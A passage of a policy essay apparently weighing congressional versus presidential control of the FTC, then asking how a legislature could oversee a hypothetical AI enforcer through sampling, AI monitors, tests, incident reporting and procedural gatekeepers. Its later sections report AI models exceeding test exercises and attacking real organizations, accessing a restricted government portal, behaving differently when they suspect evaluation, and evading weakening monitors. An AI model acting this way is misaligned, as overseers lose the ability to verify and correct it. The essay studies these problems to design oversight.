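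This was a better test than counting hearings because it compared what the subcommittee wanted with what the agency did. But it covers only 13 years, and a subcommittee's average score changes little within a year, so it would be easy to mistake another trend of the period for the subcommittee's influence. The test shows that the commission and subcommittee moved together during the activist years, but because the data end in 1976, it can't show that the change of members caused the retreat.

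Even if Weingast and Moran are right, Congress as a whole may not have been in control. They warned that committees can be quite unrepresentative, as this subcommittee was for most of the decade before 1977. An agency that obeys a few unusually liberal senators could still drift from what the enacting coalition agreed on.

### What did the theory leave out?

In letters to the magazine Regulation in 1982, Paul Chassy and Robert Katzmann argued that Weingast and Moran had credited the subcommittee with things the commission did for its own reasons. Chassy pointed out that the FTC's Republican leaders had themselves lobbied for wider powers, and that its staff under Nixon's appointees needed no encouragement from liberals in Congress. He thought Robinson-Patman cases fell because a long-serving chairman left. He attributed the fall in consumer cases to the commission writing rules instead of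 bringing individual cases, while Congress was pressing it to do the opposite.

Katzmann objected that the study ignored the House and focused on one Senate subcommittee. Business lobbyists were also becoming more skilled in those years, and the public was losing faith in regulation.

Weingast and Moran accepted that the FTC's staff had plenty of policy ideas of their own, but argued that the ones that survive are those that please legislators' constituents. They compared the agency to a company designing a factory. Union rules and unreliable suppliers affect the design, but nobody could predict it without knowing that the company wants profits.

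Moe's article attacked the theory more broadly. The theory assumed that Congress controlled agencies and explained how such control might work, without showing that it did. Ban and Hill quote Moe's complaint that it offers "little more than an assertion" about the power of rewards and punishments. An agency has its own aims and must also satisfy the president, the White House budget office and several committees that may disagree. Moe argued that Weingast and Moran had exaggerated Congress's role by leaving out Nixon, and he considered their statistical results spurious.

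Moe doubted each of the tools Congress supposedly had for controlling the commission. New laws are hard to pass, budget cuts can't make an agency enforce more, and presidents choose the commissioners, usually without much resistance from the Senate. Moe makes a similar point about the National Labor Relations Board in *Interests, Institutions, and Positive Theory* (1987). The board's budget depended on a formula based on its expected caseload, but business and labor cared most about how the board decided cases, and the budget did not affect those decisions.

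In 1980, Congress passed a law and let the commission's money run out. It was responding to an agency that had gone ahead with kid-vid despite the change in the Senate. This is good evidence that Congress could stop the FTC, but much weaker evidence that it had been steering the FTC all along.

Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, suggest that besides delegation and abdication there may be acquiescence, in which Congress goes along with something the executive branch started. If Nixon's chairmen rebuilt the FTC and the subcommittee liked the result, the two would agree without either having controlled the other.

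### Why do the same events fit both accounts?

Suppose the public becomes angry with business. Voters elect more consumer activists to the Senate, and the president appoints a more activist chairman. The subcommittee's average score rises from 40 to 70, and the share of consumer cases rises from 30% to 60%. A researcher would find that each extra point on the score goes with one more percentage point of consumer cases. But if the chairman chose those cases, the share would have been the same with a completely different subcommittee.

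The two accounts make different predictions only when the subcommittee and the commission's leaders want different things:

| Period | Subcommittee | FTC leadership | What the FTC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Mostly activist | Cautious | Mostly traditional work |
| 1970–1976 | Activist | Activist | More consumer protection |
| 1977–1980 | Increasingly hostile | Activist | Continued until Congress intervened |
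| From 1981 | Mostly hostile | Cautious | Retreated |

The second and fourth periods saw the most dramatic changes, but they can't show which account is right. In the other two, the commission seems to have followed its own leaders. Weingast and Moran would disagree about the late 1960s, because they date the cooperation between the agency and the subcommittee from 1966. They treat the late 1970s as a temporary delay, made worse by a stubborn chairman, Michael Pertschuk. That explanation works for investigations that had begun years earlier, but less well for kid-vid, which the commission formally proposed more than a year after the subcommittee changed.

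Pertschuk is also an awkward case for Moe. President Carter appointed him, but he had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the law that the FTC enforced. Whether the president or the committee appears to have been in control depends on which of them he is taken to represent.

Better evidence would come from times when only the subcommittee or only the agency's leadership changed. If a senator's sudden death made a subcommittee more conservative while the agency's leaders stayed the same, a prompt change in the agency's cases would support congressional control. If a new agency chairman changed the cases while the subcommittee stayed the same, that would support Moe. Internal records could show whether officials had dropped projects because they expected trouble in Congress. Such changes are too rare at a single agency, so researchers would need to compare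 many agencies. Ban and Hill describe the wider debate as unresolved after decades of research.

I think Congress set the outer limits of what the FTC could do, and the commission's leaders had a lot of freedom within them. In 1980, the FTC was using powers that Congress had confirmed five years earlier, on projects that legislators had often encouraged, so it's misleading to say that Congress was returning a runaway agency to its mandate. The politicians' wishes had changed more than anything else, which makes this coalitional drift at least as much as bureaucratic drift.

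### The procedures outlasted the politicians

After the early 1980s the FTC seldom used the 1975 procedures to write new rules and mostly went back to suing individual companies. When Congress wanted rules on particular subjects, such as telemarketing or children's privacy online, it let the commission use ordinary notice and comment instead. Legislators evidently saw the heavier procedures as an obstacle they could remove where they wanted the agency to act.

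The commission returned to the 1975 procedures in the 2020s. In 2024 it used them to adopt rules against fake reviews and against scammers who pose as businesses or government agencies. It also adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start.

Industry groups sued over the click-to-cancel rule, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down before its main provisions took effect. The court ruled that the commission should have published a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, which the 1980 law required for any rule that would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The commission had estimated that the effect would be smaller, and it went ahead without the analysis even after an administrative law judge found that the effect would be larger.

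So a procedure from 1980 stopped an FTC rule 45 years later. The legislators who wrote the procedure had long since left, and no current majority had to agree to stop the rule. The decision also shows that such a procedure can stop a rule whatever its merits. Consumers lost this one because a document was missing, and the court did not say that the rule was unfair to companies or outside the FTC's mandate.

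### What happens when the president can dismiss the commissioners?

The law allowed a president to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt had fired a commissioner without giving a cause. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them in office was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

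Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that anyone who exercises this power must answer to the president.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But similar protections at dozens of other commissions now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection, while Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*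 (2026) describes it more narrowly as a ruling that the governor should have had a chance to argue her case.

Politicians had valued agency independence partly as a way to protect a mandate. McCubbins and colleagues expected Congress to keep building defenses against the president's influence over agencies. Froomkin's *In Defense of Administrative Agency Autonomy* (1987) warned that without independent agencies, Congress would lose the most practical of its few remaining tools for keeping officials to its intentions.

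That protection was never complete. *Not So Independent Agencies* gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which in 2003 relaxed its limits on owning both newspapers and television stations, after President George W. Bush had appointed three commissioners. The FTC has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, so a president who waited for terms to expire would fill about three seats in four years. In practice seats open faster, because FTC chairs customarily resign when the other party wins the White House. The chair did so in early 2025, which left two Republicans, two Democrats and a vacancy for President Trump to fill.

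Trump would therefore probably have had a majority within months anyway. The dismissals ended the tie sooner and removed the people best placed to raise an alarm. A commissioner from the minority party sees the agency's confidential work, understands it and can publish a dissent, and few outside groups can do all three.

The majority thought independence often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. Weingast and Moran believed something close to this about the FTC, though Moe's evidence suggests presidents had plenty of influence even under the old rules. The ruling should increase that influence, and it makes delegation riskier for a coalition that expects to lose power. Such a coalition may prefer an insulated agency to a controlled one, but Congress can no longer insulate an agency like the FTC in this way.

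Congress could delegate less, but taking back powers it has already granted would require a new law, which Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, expects a president would veto. The Congressional Research Service lists other options, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. The wording of such rules would matter, because if a decision needs four fifths of the commissioners in office, a president can fire the dissenters and let the rest vote unanimously. Firing them wouldn't help if the rule required four votes regardless of vacancies.

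The procedures of 1975 and 1980 also remain in force, and they bind the president's appointees as they bound Pertschuk. But they mostly restrain a commission that wants to make new rules, and do little about one that stops bringing cases because the president told it to.

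## Could people monitor an AI enforcer that works faster than they do?

Suppose a legislature gave an AI system authority to apply an agreed set of rules, such as pollution limits or the conditions for a benefit, and to enforce its rulings without waiting for an official's approval. This AI enforcer is hypothetical, but governments are already exploring AI for processing taxes, checking benefit claims and assessing risks in law enforcement. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) cites an estimate that British government services involve about a billion small transactions a year. That is about 2.7 million a day, so a million rulings a day is a plausible workload for an AI enforcer.

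With an AI enforcer, the legislature would still be delegating to an agent that knows more than it does. It would lose some of the tools Congress uses to oversee officials but gain a few that no legislature has had.

### How would an AI enforcer differ from a human agency?

| | Human agency | AI enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often takes weeks or months, so overseers can step in | Could rule in seconds, before anyone reads the case |
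| Volume | Depends on the number of staff | Depends mainly on computing power |
| Reasons | Officials can explain a decision, though they may mislead | The system can produce an explanation, which may not match how it reached the ruling |
| Threats | Officials can lose jobs, budgets and reputations | The system has no career or budget to lose |
| Records | Incomplete files and memories | Potentially a log of every input and action |
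| Tests | Nobody can rerun an official's working day | Testers can run the same case thousands of times |
| Correction | Managers retrain or replace people one at a time | Retraining can change every copy at once |

The logs would mostly solve the problem of hidden action, because a complete log would quickly show any inspection the enforcer had skipped. They would help much less with hidden knowledge, since a legislator could read every step that led to a ruling on a chemical and still not know whether the ruling was right.

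Losing the threats matters because much of Congress's influence depends on officials anticipating punishment. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that pay and penalties don't carry over to AI agents, which pursue whatever objective their developers gave them. Kolt thinks building in something like self-interest could backfire, because a system that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the people it worked for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty, which threats can't fix.

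Legislators could threaten the company that supplies the system instead. The company has contracts and a reputation to protect, and it may be the only one able to retrain the system. But legislators would then have to monitor the company as well as the enforcer.

Wuttke and colleagues argue that six standard assumptions of principal-agent theory are all relevant to AI in government, though some need adjusting. In the standard model, for example, the agent strays out of self-interest, but an AI system with no self-interest can still stray because of biased training data or a badly specified goal. The principal can also dictate the contract in the standard model, while a government that buys AI may have to accept the supplier's terms.

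Writers on AI risk had argued about the theory several years earlier. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that people might gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the research on principals and agents gave no reason to think that smarter agents are harder to control. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in a 2020 LessWrong post, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They found that economists had rarely modeled agents far more capable than their principals and had usually assumed that someone could enforce the contract, so the literature was weak evidence for either side.

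### What if the overseers can't follow the reasoning?

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of governance generally assume, without saying so, that overseers and the people they oversee have comparable minds. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators with a few staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and choose different ones next time. Even if the bank is secretive, hearings and appointments still give legislators some control.

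Rost expects these checks to fail together when the agent is far more capable than its overseers, because all of them depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work. Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of violations. If they fail independently, only 2.7% of violations escape all three. But if all three rely on the same people to recognize a violation, they might all miss the same 30%.

This argument is about a superintelligent system, one that is substantially more capable than every human institution across a broad range of subjects. An AI enforcer might be much faster than officials without being that much more capable. Many of its rulings could also be easy to check. If the limit is 5 tons and the factory emitted 9, people can see that the factory broke the rule without understanding how the system works.

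Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better research tools might reveal, from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Speed doesn't cause the second problem, so it helps to ask first how speed alone affects police-patrol oversight, assuming that human readers recognize a violation when they see one.

### Can people check a million rulings a day?

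Suppose the enforcer makes a million rulings a day, one in a thousand falls outside its mandate, and legislative staff read 200 at random each day. The chance that all 200 are within the mandate is 0.999 to the 200th power, or about 82%, so the staff have about an 18% chance of finding at least one violation that day.

| Share of rulings outside the mandate | Chance of finding one in a day | Chance of finding one in 14 days | Violations in effect after 14 days |
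|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 94% | 14,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 14 |

A human agency that made only 10,000 rulings a day, with the same share of violations, would be about as likely to get caught. The chance of catching violations depends on how many rulings the staff read and how common violations are, so volume doesn't weaken sampling. But higher volume multiplies the harm done before anyone can correct it. In those 14 days, the human agency would have made 140 bad rulings instead of 14,000.

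More readers would help catch common violations. To have a 95% chance of finding one within a day, the staff would need to read about 3,000 rulings. At half an hour each, that would take about 190 people working eight-hour days, which is a large staff for a legislative committee but not for a government that has just automated a large agency. Random sampling can't catch rare violations at a reasonable cost, however serious they are. For violations that occur once in a million rulings, the staff would need to read about three million to have the same chance of finding one, and that is everything the enforcer produces in three days.

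The staff could also sample rulings from every category of case. Different officials make different mistakes, but a single AI system may make the same mistake in every similar case. Suppose the rulings fall into 100 categories and all 1,000 daily violations are in one small category, where half the rulings are wrong. Staff who read two rulings from each category would still read only 200, but their chance of finding a violation within a day would rise from 18% to 75%. They could then search the logs for similar cases and reopen them all. Sampling this way helps only if the mistakes follow categories that the staff thought to use.

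These figures get worse if readers don't always recognize a violation. If they recognize half of those they read, the chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand violation in 14 days falls from 94% to about 75%. If they recognize one in ten, it falls to 24%. Readers may also object to correct rulings. If they objected to 1% of those, they would raise about two false objections a day and come across a real violation only once every five days.

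### Could AI systems do the monitoring?

Kolt calls using AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially perilous. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the practice as already typical, with one advanced AI agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning.

In the same example, an AI monitor could help staff find many more violations. Suppose it reads all million rulings, flags 90% of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other rulings. It will flag about 10,900 rulings, of which 900 are real violations. Staff who read 200 of the flagged rulings a day should find about 16 violations daily, compared with one every five days when they read at random.

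The monitor would still miss 100 violations a day. If the staff also read 50 unflagged rulings every day, they would have only a 7% chance of finding any of the missed violations in 14 days, so they would be unlikely to discover what kind they were. This is especially worrying if the monitor and the enforcer are copies of the same model, because they may share blind spots. Kolt also warns that AI monitors could make people trust the whole arrangement more, so a failure would do more damage.

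#### Who is responsible for the whole system?

Adding more AI reviewers may not solve this. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, an often fatal reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't do both, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

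Each team had one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent were therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave, and a good result on one task didn't predict a good result on another.

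Srinivasan and colleagues had the agents review each other's work, but this did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The agents tended to stick to their own part of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap.

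In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent had both the responsibility for meeting them and the power to change anyone's work. A legislature could organize AI monitors the same way. If each monitor checks only whether a ruling follows from the evidence in the case file, a thousand of them could approve every ruling without noticing that the enforcer has stopped inspecting remote mines.

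The experiment tested teams writing software, not monitors policing another system, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Its results are a good reason to assign responsibility clearly, but we can't use them to estimate how often AI monitors would fail.

#### Is monitoring getting harder?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) tracked the properties that monitoring relies on as they tested new models before release. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

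AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. But AISI's researchers saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. A legislature that approved an AI enforcer because its monitors worked well would have to check the monitors again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

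### What can tests show if the system suspects a test?

Besides monitoring, oversight includes auditing a model before anyone uses it and investigating incidents afterward, according to *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 interviews with experts. Repeatable tests help with both. Feinstein could only compare similar agency problems, but testers can give an AI system the same case with and without a particular fact and compare the rulings.

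The value of these tests depends on whether the system behaves the same way outside them. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, 96% of the time, whether it might be in an evaluation.

Suppose an enforcer exceeds its mandate in one of every 1,000 real cases, but in only one of every 10,000 cases that it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of the tests, testers would see a violation about once in 7,400 tests. They would underestimate the real rate by a factor of about seven, and running more tests would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

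A system that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2 connected the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior or in which direction.

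It could even make behavior worse. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

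Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then repeated the exercise in simulated copies (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

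This complicates Kolt's point about competence, since a model that can identify an action as harmful to people has the relevant knowledge. It also limits what overseers can learn from logs. Even if an AI enforcer logged a reason for every ruling, investigators would have to check those reasons against the facts rather than accept them as explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model appears to have treated the situation as unreal.

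Police-patrol oversight of completed rulings avoids part of the problem, because if staff choose their 200 rulings after the enforcer has made them, it can't treat those cases differently from the rest. For ordinary cases, a random sample of real rulings is better evidence than any number of simulated ones. Tests are still necessary before the system starts work, and for emergencies too rare to appear in a sample.

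### Who would raise the alarm?

People harmed by a ruling can complain without waiting for staff to pick their case. Suppose the enforcer penalizes 200,000 people a day, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of those wrongly penalized complain, and so do 2% of the others, the legislature will receive about 4,080 complaints a day, of which 100 are justified. Although most complaints are unjustified, staff who read 200 of them a day should find about five wrongful penalties, compared with about one if they read 200 penalties at random.

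This calculation assumes that every violation hurts someone who notices it. When a factory wrongly escapes a fine, there may be no complaint, just as with a human agency. An AI enforcer that was too lenient could therefore make thousands of mistakes a day without setting off an alarm. The usual conditions for believing a complaint would still apply, and people could use AI to write any number of convincing complaints.

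#### Who would be told?

A breach in 2026 shows that a warning can take almost three months to arrive. On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted website for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the responsible government agency, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, though OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

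Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays inside the government.

The direct harm seems to have been small, and the model was not enforcing anything. But the notice took 84 days, and an AI enforcer that made 1,000 rulings outside its mandate every day would have made 84,000 in that time. The case also shows that an alarm is weak when it depends on the company responsible for the violation, especially if the people affected can't see what happened.

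Laws increasingly require such companies to report. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems for policing and public benefits, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They generally have at most 15 days after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and some of the most serious cases. Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to those authorities, and EU whistleblower protections cover people who report violations. Some people affected by a high-risk system's decision can also demand an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which made the timetable less certain.

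California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also requires a channel for reports from the public. It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

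These rules create fire alarms for AI, but they place duties on companies and other organizations, not on an AI enforcer. They also define an incident differently than a legislature overseeing an enforcer would. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a system that wrongly fined 14,000 small firms probably wouldn't qualify. In Europe, those fines might count as a serious incident if they violated fundamental rights. But an enforcer could exceed its mandate while its supplier complied with the AI Act in full, so the firms would need a right of appeal under the law that created the enforcer.

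Complaints can also disappear inside the government. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that sort and summarize information for officials with the court eunuchs of China's Tang dynasty. The eunuchs began as messengers and gained power by deciding which reports reached the emperor first. An AI enforcer that sorted the complaints about its own rulings would be in a similar position.

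Niu also examined publicly recorded AI failures across countries from 2016 to 2024. Governments with greater administrative capacity and more digital services tended to have fewer recorded failures, after allowing for the growth of each country's AI industry. They may have resolved failures before the public heard of them, or they may have had fewer to begin with. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and researchers face the same difficulty when Congress never punishes an agency. A legislature shouldn't take a lack of complaints about an AI enforcer as proof that it is working well.

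#### Who could act?

The warning has to reach someone with the power to stop the system. After the incident in its own tests, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. It tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and by October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI was able to pause because nobody relied on those tests for a daily service.

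A government that relied on an AI enforcer might not have that option. Wuttke and colleagues call this problem dependency. As a government replaces experienced staff with AI, it loses the ability to take the work back. Suppose an agency suspends an enforcer that handles a million cases a day and has kept 100 officials who can each decide 50. The officials can decide 5,000 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 995,000 daily. Overseers may then leave a faulty system running because stopping it would hurt more people than its mistakes do.

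Voters seem to sense some of this. In a UK survey experiment, Wuttke and colleagues showed people descriptions of AI used in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When the descriptions emphasized efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When the descriptions emphasized that officials couldn't assess the AI's decisions, that citizens couldn't challenge them, or that the government couldn't easily go back to working without AI, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment didn't measure how much control people would really have.

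A partial suspension would be easier to use than a complete one. The agency could stop the enforcer from closing factories but let it continue issuing routine permits, or treat its rulings as recommendations until an official confirmed them. But at a million rulings a day, even a week of arguing about who may order a suspension would let another 7,000 violations take effect. The legislature would have to decide who has that power, and set any other limits on the enforcer, before it started work.

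## Which procedural limits could hold an AI enforcer to its mandate?

Some procedures restrain human agencies because officials need information from outsiders or are short of time and money. Others work because a decision has no effect until the agency meets a condition. Nobody has tried these procedures on an AI enforcer, so any judgment about which would carry over is an inference from how they work on people.

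| Procedure | Why it restrains a human agency | Would it restrain an AI enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on evidence from outside groups | The agency can't easily get the evidence elsewhere | Less, if the enforcer collects its own |
| Long records and replies to comments | They use up staff time and money | Hardly, because the enforcer could write them in minutes |
| Lawsuits by affected people | A court can cancel the decision | Yes, if courts can keep up |
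| Advance notice and waiting periods | The decision has no effect until the period ends | Yes, if someone else controls when it takes effect |
| Burden of proof | The decision has no effect without enough evidence | Yes, if someone else judges the evidence |
| Limits on subject matter | A decision on any other subject has no effect | Yes, if someone else decides where the limits lie |
| Expiry dates | The agency's authority ends unless the legislature renews it | Yes, if someone else can cut off its powers |

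An agency with its own laboratories needs less help from industry, and an AI enforcer with access to emissions sensors, satellite images and tax records might need hardly any. A manufacturers' association could still submit cost figures, but the enforcer could check them or do without them. That would make the enforcer harder to mislead, but legislators could no longer steer it much by choosing whose information it needs.

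Paperwork would also slow an AI enforcer much less than it slows a human agency. As Caputo recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. An AI enforcer might do the same work in a day, leaving legislators who relied on that delay without time to react. They would have to set the delay as a fixed number of days instead. They would also have to limit how many changes the enforcer could propose at once, because people can't read a thousand proposals in the time they need for one.

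### Who could stop a ruling from taking effect?

If the enforcer can take a fine directly from a factory's bank account, it could break a 30-day waiting period as easily as any other rule. The waiting period is much stronger if the bank refuses to pay until 30 days have passed and a court has signed the order. The bank only has to check the date and the signature, and doesn't have to understand the ruling.

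Land registries, electricity companies and police forces could act as gatekeepers in the same way. The enforcer must not control their computer systems or the court's signature. A written instruction to leave those systems alone might not be enough, given that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its test exercise and attacked real organizations. The gatekeepers would also need legal protection if a government pressured them to skip the check.

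It is harder to enforce limits on subject matter, because people can disagree about where a subject ends. Rost describes three ways an AI system's authority could spread, and suggests a different remedy for each:

- **Success:** Legislatures may give the system more subjects because it handled the first one well. Each step is lawful, so the remedy is a constitutional limit that is hard to change.
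- **Crisis:** The system may go beyond its mandate in an emergency, and people may approve afterward because it helped. The remedy is to agree on emergency rules in advance.
- **Overlap:** A system that protects a river can find good reasons to regulate farming, housing and roads. The remedy is an independent body that decides where the mandate ends.

Rost was writing about a superintelligent system, but all three could happen with a less capable one.

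The Roman Republic put a six-month expiry date on the powers of its emergency dictators, and Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in 458 BC and resigned within 16 days. Rost points out that this system relied on social expectations and the dictator's fear of the consequences. An AI enforcer has no reputation or career to protect, so the gatekeepers would have to enforce its expiry date by refusing its orders from that day. Even then, a government that had let its experienced staff go might feel forced to renew the AI's mandate.

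### What does administrative law suggest about delegating to AI?

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks when people should let AI systems make decisions about how to govern AI. Caputo draws several lessons from how American law handles delegation to agencies:

- People should delegate for a specific purpose and state a principle to guide the decisions.
- They should keep some matters largely for themselves, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military.
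- The AI system should give reasons and follow a set process, which partly makes up for people's inability to judge the decision itself.
- It should take comments from the public into account and respond to them.

In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system allocates a company's limited resources for testing the safety of its models. The system would have to explain its choices and get a person's approval for any very large shift.

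Human approval and reserved subjects should carry over to an AI enforcer, because they determine whether a decision is valid. A guiding principle offers weaker protection. The Supreme Court declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine in 2025, so a stated principle still does little by itself to confine human agencies.

It is also uncertain whether requiring reasons would hold an AI enforcer to its mandate. American courts expect an agency to defend a decision with the reasons it actually had. Caputo suggests that tools for examining an AI system's reasoning might make this easier to check than it is with people, but AISI has found that many of the properties such checks rely on are weakening. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of governing AI.

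### Can procedure replace trust in the enforcer's aims?

Courts can check an agency's file more easily than its judgment or motives. In Caputo's 2026 article, procedure therefore substitutes for officials' alignment with the law, because nobody can verify that alignment.

Caputo thinks AI might eventually reduce the need for this substitute. Training acts on an AI system's objectives more directly than pay and promotion act on an official's. If researchers could verify that a system pursued the goals in the statute, the law could require less procedure. Whether they could is very uncertain, and Caputo lists several known ways training goes wrong, including systems that only pretend to adopt their trainers' goals.

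In the meantime, Caputo proposes three changes to the law:

- **A dossier on each AI system** would record what it is for, how the agency tested and monitors it, and how it has changed.
- **A rule for updates** would require notice and an explanation whenever a new version materially changed the outcomes, the reasoning or who was affected. If the update changed the rule in practice, the agency would have to follow the usual procedure for amending a rule.
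- **Deference to audits** would lead courts to presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set standards for testing and independent verification. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

The rule for updates seems especially useful for an AI enforcer. Suppose the enforcer decides a million benefit claims a day and refuses 10% of them. If a new version refuses 14%, it will turn down another 40,000 people a day, even though nobody has changed the rules. Testers could discover this in advance by running the same past cases through both versions.

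The audits are less reassuring for individuals. An audit might show that a system is right 99% of the time, but someone in the other 1% still needs an appeal. Caputo also admits that the dossier could become another layer of paperwork. The proposal succeeds only if the resources needed for oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

Caputo mostly describes AI that assists human agencies, with named officials who answer for the results. AI could handle routine claims and help with technical rules, but people would still decide questions of value, such as how much privacy to give up for security. An AI enforcer that acts without an official's approval goes beyond this assisting role.

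### Could a panel hold the most serious rulings?

A legislature could let routine rulings take effect at once and hold for review only those that would do the most lasting damage if wrong. It could hold every irreversible ruling, such as an order to demolish a building, and every ruling in which the enforcer claims a new kind of power. If these made up 1% of a million rulings a day, 10,000 would arrive each day, 50 times as many as a panel reading 200 a day could handle. After 30 days, 294,000 rulings would be waiting.

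The government could hire more readers. At half an hour per ruling, it would need about 625 people to read all 10,000, which a large program could afford. But the government might be tempted to make the existing panel work faster instead. The panel has about 100 hours of reading time a day, so it would have 36 seconds for each of the 10,000 rulings. People often accept a computer's recommendation without checking it (automation bias). Caputo suggests looking for reviewers who approve decisions faster than they could read them, or who never overrule the system.

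Without many more readers, the legislature has to decide what happens to rulings that nobody reads:

- **They take effect unless someone objects.** If the people affected have 14 days to object and 2% do, the panel receives 200 cases a day and can read them all. But if objecting is free and always brings a longer delay, almost everyone who stands to lose will object.
- **They have no effect unless the panel approves them.** No violation slips through because people failed to notice it. But 98% of the held rulings would go nowhere, including orders to close factories that are poisoning their neighbors.

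The better choice depends on the ruling. The first rule suits most irreversible rulings, because someone whose building faces demolition, for example, has a strong reason to object. But someone whom the enforcer fines $50 under a new power may find it easier to pay than to object, and the enforcer could then use that power on others. New powers should therefore require approval.

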